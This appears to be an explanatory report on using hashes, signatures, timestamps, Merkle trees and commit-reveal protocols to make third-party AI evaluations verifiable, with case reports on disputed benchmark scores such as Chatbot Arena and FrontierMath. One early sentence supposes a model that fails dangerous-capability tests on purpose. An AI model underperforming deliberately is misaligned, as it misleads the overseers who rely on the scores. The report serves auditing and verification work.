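# Cryptographic commitments and provenance records for third-party AI evaluations

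## What an audit record has to prove, and the basic tools

A third-party AI evaluation is a test of an AI model by an organisation other than the one that built it. Regulators, customers and journalists have to trust the scores, because they can seldom check which version of the model was tested, under what settings, or whether the testers dropped runs that scored badly. Cryptographic commitments and provenance records can replace part of that trust with checks that outsiders can repeat. A commitment is a published value that fixes hidden data, so its owner can reveal the data later but cannot change it. A provenance record is a checkable account of where a file came from and what people or programs did to it.

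### One score and what lies behind it

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 prompts to a developer's model through an API, the interface that lets outside programs send text to a model and receive its replies. Every prompt asks for help with something harmful. A grader, which may be a simple program or a second model, marks 37 of the replies as harmful, and the auditor publishes a rate of 3.7 percent. That figure depends on many artifacts, which are held by different parties.

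| Artifact | Who holds it | What others take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | Developer and host | That the model name in the API matches the weights in use |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text) | Developer, auditor or both | That the developer added no hidden instructions for this customer |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature (how much chance enters the choice of words) | Auditor requests them, host applies them | That the host applied what the auditor requested |
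| Tool code, if the model can search or run programs | Whoever runs the tools | That the tools worked as described |
| Test prompts | Auditor | That the auditor chose them before seeing replies |
| Grader | Auditor | That one grader, unchanged, marked every reply |
| Transcripts | Auditor, and usually the host's logs | That they are real and unedited |
| Scores | Auditor | That no other runs exist |

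A skeptic may ask four questions about the 3.7 percent figure. *Identity* is whether this model, with these settings, produced the replies. *Integrity* is whether anyone has altered a prompt, a reply or a score since. *Order* is which parts of the evaluation the parties fixed first. A grader that the auditor chose after reading the replies deserves less confidence than one chosen before. *Completeness*, which is easy to underrate, is whether anything is missing. If the auditor sets aside 20 of the 37 harmful transcripts as technical errors, the rate falls to 17 in 980, or 1.7 percent, even though every remaining transcript is genuine.

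### Who might cheat, and for what

The developer usually wants a good score before a release. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, mention that a developer could get one dishonestly by training the model on the audit prompts, deleting its prediction logs, or replacing the audited model with an unaudited one. In the running example, the developer could also recognise the auditor's account and route its calls to a more cautious model than the public gets. On a test of dangerous abilities, a low score makes the model look safe, so the developer may gain from a model that fails on purpose.

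An auditor who wants another contract from the developer gains from a flattering score, while one who depends on public attention may gain more from an alarming one. An auditor can get either by choosing among several runs, settings or graders, and could save a lot of money by inventing some of the transcripts.

The host is the party whose machines run the test. It may be the developer or a cloud company that earns more by serving a compressed copy of the model while charging for the full one. A host can also copy valuable weights or confidential test prompts. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) assumes mutual suspicion: the developer does not share its weights, the auditor shows its code and data only to a regulator, and neither has reason to trust the machines. Two parties can also collude, and a record that only they can check is then of little use to anyone else.

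These tools do not show whether the test measures anything worth knowing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that countries evaluating each other's models must ensure that they test the correct model, that the process is secure for both sides, and that the evaluation is effective. They expect technical measures to help with the first two, but think many important properties may stay hard to verify even then, because the science of evaluation is young. If the 1,000 prompts were badly worded, or so familiar that any model would refuse them, a flawless record would still prove where the result came from, but the result would be uninformative.

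### Where the idea comes from

Two papers from 2020 gave the subject most of its vocabulary. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked how developers could move from ethical principles to "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely. They recommended third-party auditing and audit trails, which are traceable logs of the steps in a system's operation and perhaps its design and testing. They observed that AI systems lacked such logs. They left open who should pay the auditors.

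*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes *input verification*, which checks that information comes from a trusted source, from *output verification*, which checks properties of the computation performed on it. The paper also describes a "bundling problem", in which people often cannot prove one fact without revealing others, as when a driver shows a whole licence to prove their age. An auditor has the same problem if defending one transcript means publishing all 1,000 prompts, which the next developer can then train on.

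### Hashes

A hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint of a file. The common standard SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Suppose the settings file in the running example contains only the temperature, written as a single character. Its SHA-256 hash begins 5feceb66ffc86f38 if that character is 0 and 6b86b273ff34fce1 if it is 1. The two files differ by one bit, but their hashes have no visible relation.

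NIST, the US standards institute, calls such hash functions secure because nobody can feasibly find a message that fits a given hash, or two different messages that share one. A reader who has the correct 64-character hash can therefore use it to check a weights file of many gigabytes. On its own, a hash establishes only the file's integrity, and only if the reader's copy of the hash is correct. Someone who can replace both the file and the published hash will pass the check.

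A hash of the weights identifies one exact file. But the auditor in the running example never receives that file, only replies through the API, and the hash doesn't show which model produced them. The developer can publish the hash of one model and serve another. Ruling this out requires evidence about the computation itself, so Schnabl and colleagues do both the hashing and the testing inside a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated environment that can report which software it runs.

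A bare hash also doesn't hide its contents very well. Anyone who suspects that the temperature was 0 or 1 can hash both values and compare the results with the original hash. Proper commitments prevent this by mixing in random data.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature identifies who signed a message, which a hash alone cannot do. Only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The signer normally hashes the message and signs the hash, so any later change to the message makes the check fail.

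If the developer's server signs each reply together with the prompt and the model's name, the auditor can't fabricate an incriminating reply and the developer can't deny sending a real one. The signature therefore provides integrity and also shows who signed the reply, which is input verification in the sense of Trask and colleagues. It doesn't prove the model's identity, because it identifies only the holder of the key, who can sign a false model name. The signed record still has some value if a leak or later test reveals that a different model was used, because it shows that the developer made the false claim.

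In December 2026, it became less certain how long audit records can rely on digital signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) inferred from a US National Security Agency warning that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than engineers had thought. These curves include P-256 and Ed25519, which a great many signatures use. However, Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that US agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat".

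For signatures, the replacement is ML-DSA, a standard designed to withstand quantum computers. The two companies say that their findings do not affect it, and Valsorda sees no new concern about it. Anthropic published a separate result on the mathematics behind ML-DSA. The result offers no practical attack, but Otto notes that it left the company somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run.

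Evaluation records are more exposed to the risk of someone working out a private signing key than a web connection that lasts a few seconds, because a dispute about a score may come years after the test. Anyone who works out an old key could sign an invented transcript and backdate it to the week of the audit. The developer could also plausibly dismiss an honest transcript as a forgery. New records should use ML-DSA signatures, and old ones need evidence of their date that does not depend on the old key.

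### Trusted timestamps

To obtain a trusted timestamp, a party sends the hash of a file to an outside service, which adds the time and signs the two together. The service does not need to see the file. The signed timestamp shows that the file existed no later than the stated time, though the file may be years older.

In the running example, the auditor could have the prompt list and the grader timestamped before the first API call, so that readers know the auditor wrote neither to suit the replies. A timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain time. To show that the file was not made before a certain time, a party can include in it something that nobody could have known earlier, such as a figure published that morning.

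All this assumes that the service is honest and its key is safe, and the service's signature may use the algorithms now under suspicion. Forgery is harder if many independent people kept copies of the timestamped hash from the time, since a forger would have to alter every copy. The hash looks safer than the signature because the agency's advice, as Otto describes it, is to inventory public-key algorithms, and SHA-256 is not one of them.

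### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree lets the auditor sign and timestamp a single hash that covers 1,000 transcripts, instead of signing and timestamping each transcript separately. The auditor hashes each transcript, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, remains. Changing a single letter in any transcript changes its hash and every hash above it, up to the root.

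The useful part is the *inclusion proof*, which shows that one transcript belongs to the tree without showing the rest. The specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, works through a tree with seven entries, d0 to d6. To check d3, a reader needs three hashes besides d3 itself:

1. Hash d3, and combine the result with the hash of its neighbour d2. This gives the hash that covers d2 and d3.
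2. Combine that with the hash that covers d0 and d1. The result covers the first four entries.
3. Combine that with the hash that covers d4, d5 and d6. The result should equal the published root.

If it does, d3 was in the tree, because finding some other text that leads to the same root would mean breaking the hash function. (The specification also puts a different byte in front of entries and of internal hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of internal hashes as an entry.)

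Each step up the tree adds one hash to the proof and roughly halves the number of groups. With 1,000 transcripts, the number of groups falls to 500, 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, so the proof needs ten hashes, which take up 320 bytes at 32 bytes each. In general, a proof for *n* entries needs about log₂(*n*) hashes, so a million transcripts would need twenty. Under the exact splitting rule of Laurie and colleagues, which puts the largest possible power of two on the left, 992 of the 1,000 transcripts need ten hashes and the last eight need only eight.

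This largely solves the bundling problem for the auditor, who can defend one disputed transcript before a regulator while keeping the other 999 prompts secret. Of the four questions, a Merkle tree by itself answers the one about integrity, and it does so for many items at once. It can prove that a transcript is in the set but not that the set is complete, so an auditor who dropped 20 harmful transcripts could still build a valid tree from the other 980. A reader who knows that the prompt list had 1,000 entries would notice that some were missing, but could not tell from the tree if the auditor had done two full runs and reported only the better one.

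### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot change earlier ones without outsiders being able to detect it. Laurie and colleagues designed theirs for the certificates that web browsers use to recognise genuine sites, but they say the mechanism would work for any kind of data. The operator keeps the entries in a Merkle tree, returns a signed timestamp for each entry it accepts, and publishes a new signed root as the tree grows.

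A *consistency proof* between an old root and a new one makes alteration detectable. Suppose a reader saved the root of the seven-entry tree when it had only four entries. The operator needs to supply only one hash, which covers the three new entries. The reader combines it with the saved root and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had changed or removed any of the first four entries, the two would not match. For a log of 1,000 entries, such a proof needs at most eleven hashes.

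A log on its own therefore establishes the order of its entries and protects the integrity of the whole history, not just of one file. However, Laurie and colleagues note that a dishonest operator can show different readers different lists, each internally consistent. Unless readers compare the roots they have received, they have to trust the operator, which the log was meant to make unnecessary.

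Completeness is still hard to prove, because a run that nobody submits leaves no trace in the log. For web certificates, the designers rely on a rule outside the mathematics. They intend browsers eventually to refuse any unlogged certificate, which would make it worthless to its owner. Under an equivalent rule for evaluations, readers would disregard any score whose run the auditor had not logged before it began. The auditor could still log ten runs and publish only the best, but anyone could count the other nine in the log.

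## Case reports of disputed AI evaluations

Several public disputes since late 2024 show which records readers have lacked. People argued about test runs that outsiders could not see, models with the same name but different weights, and test questions that a developer already had. In a few cases, the weights were correct but the model ran badly. None of the disputes centered on a forged transcript.

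### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns these "battles" into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each player's strength from its wins and losses.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million battles on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They reported that the site let some developers test several unreleased variants in private and publish only the one they preferred. To count the variants, they collected 5,800 random battles between January and March 2025, including the models' answers about their own identity. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, which was about to release its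 Llama 4 models, ten to Google and none to academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images.

This is evidence that Meta could choose among scores, but not that it did. Singh and colleagues never saw the private variants' final scores, so they could not check whether Meta published its best one. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond the evidence when it describes the lab as "publishing the top scorer".

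The benefit of such a choice is also in dispute. Picking the highest of several noisy scores raises the expected result even if all the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper reports its size inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. They also ran a small real test, entering two identical copies of the model Aya Vision 8B without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

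LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* does not contest the count of 27. It objects that the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily, and that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. The margins do overlap, but that doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who is allowed to discard the lower of two scores benefits from this kind of noise.

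LMArena's better argument is that votes keep arriving after a model's release and gradually reduce the effect of a lucky start. By its own analysis, 50 private tests give a model an advantage of about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage then shrinks towards zero. This seems a good reply for a leaderboard that keeps collecting votes, but it would not help the reader of a one-off audit, because no new data is added to the score.

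The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues call the practice an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena says it published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many variants as its capacity allows. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

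A public log recording every variant before its first vote would have settled how many variants were tested, whatever the policy was. Developers could have kept the variants confidential by logging commitments and opening them later. Singh and colleagues go further than this, asking for every score to be published permanently and for a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time. LMArena instead planned to mark a score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The new votes would remove most of the effect of luck on the score, but readers would still not learn how many variants the developer had tested.

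### One name, two models

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model, but released a different version for download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the battles. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental model consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted replies in them.

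LMArena then added the downloadable version, which came 32nd, according to a user's post of 11 April quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the entry's name included "Experimental".

If LMArena had listed a hash of the weights behind each leaderboard entry, anyone could have downloaded Maverick on the first day and seen that its hash didn't match. But if Meta hosted the tested model itself, LMArena would have had to trust Meta to give the correct hash.

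OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, led to a similar dispute about two tests, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-1. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. ARC-AGI-1, run by the nonprofit ARC Prize, is a set of reasoning puzzles that are easier for people than for machines. OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025.

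| Test | Preview, December 2024 | Released model, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Over 25% (OpenAI's test) | About 10% (Epoch AI's test) |
| ARC-AGI-1, low compute | 76% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-1, more compute | 88% ("high") | 53% ("medium") |

*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) presented the FrontierMath gap as a reason to scrutinise benchmark claims. But OpenAI had given some warning. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, attributed the December score to "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model do far more computing per problem than usual (BusinessGhana, *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*). OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's later result.

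Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for gaps between its results and OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and instructions), more compute, or a different set of problems (an earlier version had 180 private problems, and Epoch's had 290). Epoch took no part in OpenAI's runs, so it could not say which reason was correct.

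The ARC-AGI gap has a firmer explanation. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 is a different model from the preview tested in December. OpenAI also said that the preview was trained on 75 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and that the released model does not offer the preview's level of compute. ARC Prize ran the December test itself, so the scores were genuine, but they were for a model that customers could not buy.

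In both tests, a signed statement with a hash of the weights, the compute setting, the scaffold and the list of problems would have kept readers from applying the preview's scores to the product. If OpenAI had published a second hash at release, readers could have seen the mismatch before anyone reran a test.

Another allegation about a scaffold involves an earlier OpenAI model, o1. Reiter (2025) relays Alejandro Cuadron's claim that when he ran o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, it scored much lower than OpenAI had reported. In Reiter's reading, OpenAI had changed the set-up in a way that "could perhaps be justified" but that made comparison with other models meaningless. A hash of the scaffold's code would show whether two testers used the same scaffold, but not which scaffold is fair.

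### Developers who have the questions

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, which came only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who the sponsor was. *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) covered the backlash that followed in January.

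Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then stated that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a holdout set of 50. Epoch was still finalising that set, and OpenAI would receive its problems but not its solutions. In a comment under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. So when OpenAI announced its 25 percent score, outsiders had only OpenAI's word and this verbal agreement as assurance that the model had not learned the answers.

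Later models have been tested with the holdout in place. If a developer had trained its model on the solutions it held, the model should do better on those problems than on the ones whose solutions Epoch withheld. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the two results for GPT-5.4 Pro, a 2026 OpenAI model. On the main set, the model solved 52 percent of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the other 53. On Tier 4, a smaller and harder set, it solved 25 percent of the 28 problems that OpenAI had and 55 percent of the 20 that OpenAI lacked, the opposite of what leaked answers would produce. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

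This is mildly reassuring, but the holdout is small. With 53 held-out problems and a model that solves about half, the gap would have to be roughly 15 percentage points to be statistically significant by the usual test, so a developer could gain several points from leaked solutions undetected. OpenAI also has the text of every problem in the main set and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve the rest. The results also concern later models, and cannot show what went into o3's training.

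A hash could not have settled that question either. Even if a developer committed to a list of its training files and let an auditor search them for exact copies, the search would miss reworded problems. A timestamped commitment to the held-out solutions would be more useful here, because it would prove that Epoch had fixed them before the test.

Chatbot Arena raises the same issue on a larger scale, because a developer that serves its model through its own API can collect every prompt that voters send to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. To measure the effect of training on such data, they trained versions of a model on mixtures containing 0, 30 and 70 percent Arena data. The win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test that resembles the Arena's prompts, rose from 23.5 percent with no Arena data to 49.9 percent with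 70 percent. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a model, not people, as the judge. The experiment suggests that training on Arena data helps on similar prompts, but it does not show how much this affects the public ranking.

### The right weights, the wrong behaviour

Sometimes a model behaves differently from its reference version although nobody has tried to deceive anyone. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and many companies sell access to their own copies. After complaints about quality, Moonshot began to send the same 4,000 requests to its own API and to these vendors. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* checks whether each reply called a tool, meaning that the model asked to run an outside function such as a web search. The similarity score is

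F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of requests on which both the vendor's copy and the official API called a tool, FP the number on which only the vendor's copy did, and FN the number on which only the official API did.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites Moonshot's finding that some vendors reached only 61 to 72 percent similarity to the official API. These figures overstate the difference, because chance affects the choice of words and even the official API does not match itself perfectly. In Moonshot's tests of 15 November 2025, repeated runs of the official API averaged 84 percent for one version of the model and 76 percent for another, so Moonshot accepted scores above 80 and 73 percent respectively. Two vendors fell short on each version. The lowest score, 50.6 percent, is hard to explain by chance, but one vendor failed with 72.2 percent, less than four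 points below the official average.

Moonshot sells access to the model itself and so competes with the vendors it grades. But vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* found the same kind of problem from the other side. vLLM is a free program that many companies use to run models. An engineer loaded the official Kimi K2 weights into it, sent the 4,000 requests, and got 218 valid tool calls. Moonshot's API produced 1,286. The engineer traced the difference to three faults:

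1. vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often just continued the user's text.
2. vLLM converted empty messages into a small data structure, which the model's formatting file then printed into the prompt as stray text.
3. vLLM rejected some tool calls because their labels departed slightly from the expected format.

After repairs, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 and the similarity score rose to 83.6 percent, about what the official API scores when compared with itself. Another 318 calls still failed, often because the model tried to use tools not included in the request. Moonshot's official API, which serves as the reference, has an extra component that blocks such calls, so it also consists of more than the model weights.

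Moonshot's repairs changed the files that format prompts but not the weights, so a hash of the weights would have been the same when the model produced 218 valid calls and when it produced 1,007. A hash of the whole package, including the formatting files, would have changed. The engineer's report records the exact versions of the model files and vLLM, so others can repeat both tests.

In a 2026 follow-up, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI attributes to wrong sampling settings a significant portion of the strange benchmark scores that users had reported. Moonshot now enforces the temperature on its own API. It also calls differences between vendors "widespread".

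A developer can also serve its own model incorrectly. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded replies from Anthropic's Claude models in August and early September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers and, in the worst hour, on 31 August, affected 16 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. A second corrupted the output of three models for periods of a few days to just over a week. A third, in the software that prepares models for Google's chips, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Some users suspected that Anthropic was reducing quality to save money, but the company said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

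If an auditor had sent the earlier example's 1,000 prompts to Sonnet 4 during that hour, about 160 might have gone to the wrong servers. The transcripts would still have been genuine and the model's name correct. If each signed reply had also recorded which server and software version produced it, the auditor could later have found the affected replies and rerun those prompts. For the third bug, hashes of the weights and settings could have been correct even though the chip computed the wrong thing. To find that kind of fault, an auditor has to check the outputs, for example by running the same prompts on a trusted copy.

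In spring 2026 Anthropic faced similar complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool. Fortune (2026) reported that anger over the tool's performance was putting the company's goodwill at risk. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later blamed three changes:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
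- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in some sessions. It fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. One of its tests later showed a 3 percent drop, and it removed the line on 20 April.

Anthropic says that none of this affected the API. An auditor who tested the same models through the API in those weeks would have gotten accurate scores, but not for what Claude Code's users were getting. Anthropic had announced the first change inside the product, but users had no way to check the other two. A public log with a hash of each system prompt and default setting would have given them the date of every change, though not its effect. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

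### Faults on the evaluator's side

These cases show evaluators making mistakes, and making choices that a dishonest auditor could exploit. None documents an auditor who invented or hid results.

The largest mistake is in FrontierMath itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced on 12 June 2026 that Epoch had addressed errors in 42 percent of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Every earlier score, including those on both sides of the o3 dispute, therefore rests partly on faulty questions. Epoch numbers the versions and keeps a dated list of changes, so readers can at least tell which version each score belongs to.

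Evaluators also have to decide how to score runs that fail. When ARC Prize tested the released o3 at its "high" setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks and got 82 percent of those right. Counting the missing tasks as wrong would give a score of about 30 percent. ARC Prize noticed that the easier tasks tended to finish first, called the figures unrepresentative, and kept them off its leaderboard. An auditor who wanted to flatter the model or raise alarm could have reported whichever score suited that aim without altering any transcripts.

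Epoch has handled failures in several ways. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it retried each failed problem at least ten times, then marked 21 of 290 as incorrect. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it drew a random sample of 100 problems and retried until they all finished. Each choice looks reasonable and Epoch explains them openly, but a reader can't tell from an explanation written afterwards whether the evaluator chose the rule before seeing the score. A timestamped copy of the rule would show this. Epoch also discloses that xAI paid it to evaluate Grok 4 and says it kept the right to publish any result.

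### How common gaming is

These cases can't show how often developers or auditors game evaluations. A dispute begins only when somebody notices a discrepancy and has the means to check it. Llama 4's weights were public, anyone could buy access to o3, and researchers could collect battles from Chatbot Arena. A private safety test of an unreleased model gives outsiders nothing to compare, so a false score might never lead to a dispute. A list of scandals can also make gaming look more common than it is, because it leaves out the honest evaluations that nobody disputed.

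In a broader count cited by Trask, Messing and colleagues, Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of roughly half of 31 models. A developer can pick up test questions by accident along with other web text, so leakage alone does not show gaming. Estimating how often people cheat would require checking a random sample of evaluations, including many that nobody had complained about.

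## The theory of commitments and the order of steps

If Epoch AI had timestamped its rule for scoring failed runs before the test, readers would have known that it did not choose the rule to suit the result. A commitment lets an evaluator prove the same thing while keeping the rule secret until after the test.

### Hiding and binding

Cryptographers write a commitment as

com = Commit(m; r)

Here m is the message (such as a settings file), r is a random value that the committing party keeps secret, and com is the value it publishes. To open the commitment, the party reveals m and r. Anyone can then run Commit again and compare the result with com.

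A sound commitment scheme is both hiding and binding. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) defines these properties by what an attacker cannot do. *Hiding* protects the committing party by ensuring that com reveals nothing about m. If an attacker names two messages and the party secretly commits to one of them at random, no attacker with realistic computing power can guess which one noticeably better than chance. *Binding* protects everyone else by preventing the party from opening one commitment in two ways. Nobody with realistic computing power can find two different messages, each with its own r, that give the same com.

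The limit on computing power matters because no commitment scheme can be both hiding and binding against an attacker with unlimited time. If com reveals nothing about m even to such an attacker, then every possible message must have some r that produces the same com, and a committer with unlimited time could find an r that opens com to a different message.

The simplest scheme hashes the message together with r:

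com = H(m ‖ r)

The sign ‖ means that one string follows the other, and cryptographers call r a salt. The hash function makes the commitment binding. To open the commitment in two ways, a party would need to find two inputs with the same hash, which for a 256-bit hash would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

Hiding comes from the salt. Without it, an outsider can confirm a guess such as "temperature 0" by hashing it. Even a longer file can still be guessed if it consists of ordinary choices. For example, a file that combines one of 21 temperatures, 20 values of a second sampling setting, ten length limits, four levels of reasoning and 100 known system prompts has 1.68 million possible versions, which a laptop can hash in about a second. With a salt of 256 random bits, the outsider would also have to guess the salt, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

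Audit verdicts are even easier to guess than settings. In *TRUST* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing AI services, each member of a committee votes Pass or Fail, so anyone could uncover a vote from an unsalted hash by trying both options. Each auditor therefore publishes Hash(vote ‖ salt) and reveals the vote and salt after voting closes. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the same formula for numerical scores. Both protocols are meant to stop evaluators from copying one another. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) also proposes a commit-reveal protocol, for benchmark results.

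The formula is easy to get wrong in two ways. First, if the salt can have any length, "temperature 1" followed by a salt that starts with 0 is the same string as "temperature 10" followed by the rest of that salt, so a party who planned ahead could open the commitment as either. Luck and colleagues prevent this by defining the salt to have a fixed length. Second, an evaluator could publish an exact copy of a colleague's commitment without knowing its contents, wait for the colleague to open it, and then repeat the opening. Putting each evaluator's name inside the hashed text prevents this, as does a ledger that rejects duplicates.

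### A commit-reveal audit from start to finish

With commitments, the audit of 1,000 prompts that found a harmful-reply rate of 3.7 percent would go as follows.

1. The developer commits to the weights, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the tool code and the serving software, and posts the commitments to a transparency log. Each item gets its own salt, so that the developer can later open the settings without opening the weights.
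2. The auditor commits to the prompts, the grader and an analysis plan. The plan states how many runs there will be, which replies count as technical errors, and how the auditor will calculate the score. The prompts go into a Merkle tree, again with a salt for each, because otherwise anyone who guessed a prompt could confirm it from a neighbour's inclusion proof.
3. Once both sets of commitments are in the log, the auditor sends the prompts. The developer's server signs each reply.
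4. The auditor commits to the transcripts and the scores before either party opens anything.
5. The developer opens the settings, and the auditor opens the grader and the plan. The auditor may open the prompts and transcripts only to a regulator, or one at a time if somebody disputes them.
6. Whoever receives an opening recomputes the hash and compares it with the log. A regulator with the transcripts can also run the grader on them and follow the plan to see whether it gives 3.7 percent.

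Suppose the auditor wants to make the developer look good and sets aside 20 of the 37 harmful replies as technical errors. If the auditor has committed to a plan in which only an empty reply counts as an error, the regulator can see that those 20 replies contain text and return them to the harmful count. Without a committed plan, the auditor could have written a broader definition of "error" after reading the replies, and nobody could prove that the definition came later.

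A commitment to the model weights is harder to check because no developer will release the weights to the public. An inspector could hash the file on the developer's premises, but showing that each reply came from the committed weights would still take further evidence, such as a zero-knowledge proof or an attestation from a secure enclave.

A party can also refuse to open a commitment. A developer that dislikes the score might claim to have lost the salt, and an honest one might really lose it. Binding does not prevent this, since it only rules out a false opening. TRUST makes auditors deposit money and takes the deposit from anyone who commits to a vote and never reveals it. Luck and colleagues describe a similar arrangement by Daniel Kang and others, in which the developer and its client both pay into escrow and the developer loses its money if it fails or refuses to prove the accuracy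 it claimed. For a public audit, it would be cheaper for both parties to leave copies of their salts with a third party, and for readers to treat any unopened commitment as a bad result.

Finally, the value of a commitment depends on how reliable its date is. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026), a study of programs that language models build from written theories, used two independent methods to date every sealed file. First, the researchers obtained a trusted timestamp from a commercial authority. Second, they sent the file's hash to three servers of OpenTimestamps, a free service that records hashes in Bitcoin, a public ledger copied on thousands of computers. When they checked, 71 of the 76 OpenTimestamps proofs had reached the ledger. Since the cryptographic findings of December 2026, the second method has had an advantage because its date does not depend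 on anyone's signing key.

If no single timestamping service is trusted by everyone, several can be used together. *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (2026) describes a method in which a bidder collects signed times for one commitment from several services and uses the median. If five services reply and at most two are dishonest, the median falls between the earliest and latest honest times. The services see only the commitment, so they learn nothing about the bid. Auditors could use the same method.

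### The encrypted answers of First Proof

A public test of AI systems in February 2026 used something close to a commitment. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten mathematics research questions that they had already answered, with proofs of about five pages or less that had never appeared online. They posted the answers encrypted and set their release for 13 February, about a week after the questions came out. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*, the answers were due to be decrypted just before midnight.

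Committing to the answers first was useful because several questions ask only whether something is true or exists. Without a prior record, a skeptic could have suspected that the mathematicians took an answer from one of the AI proofs, or changed their own after reading the proofs. The encryption also kept the solutions from AI systems, which Abouzaid and colleagues allowed to search the internet.

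Encryption guarantees hiding but not always binding. The textbook example is the one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key of the same length. Its user can later produce a false key that turns the encrypted text into any other message of that length. This would be very hard to do for a five-page proof with the ciphers in common use, but a salted hash next to each encrypted file would have removed the doubt. The mathematicians also ran the site that held the files, so an outsider could have detected a swap only by saving a copy beforehand. They had little reason to swap files, since they had no funding for the project and none of them worked for or advised an AI company during it.

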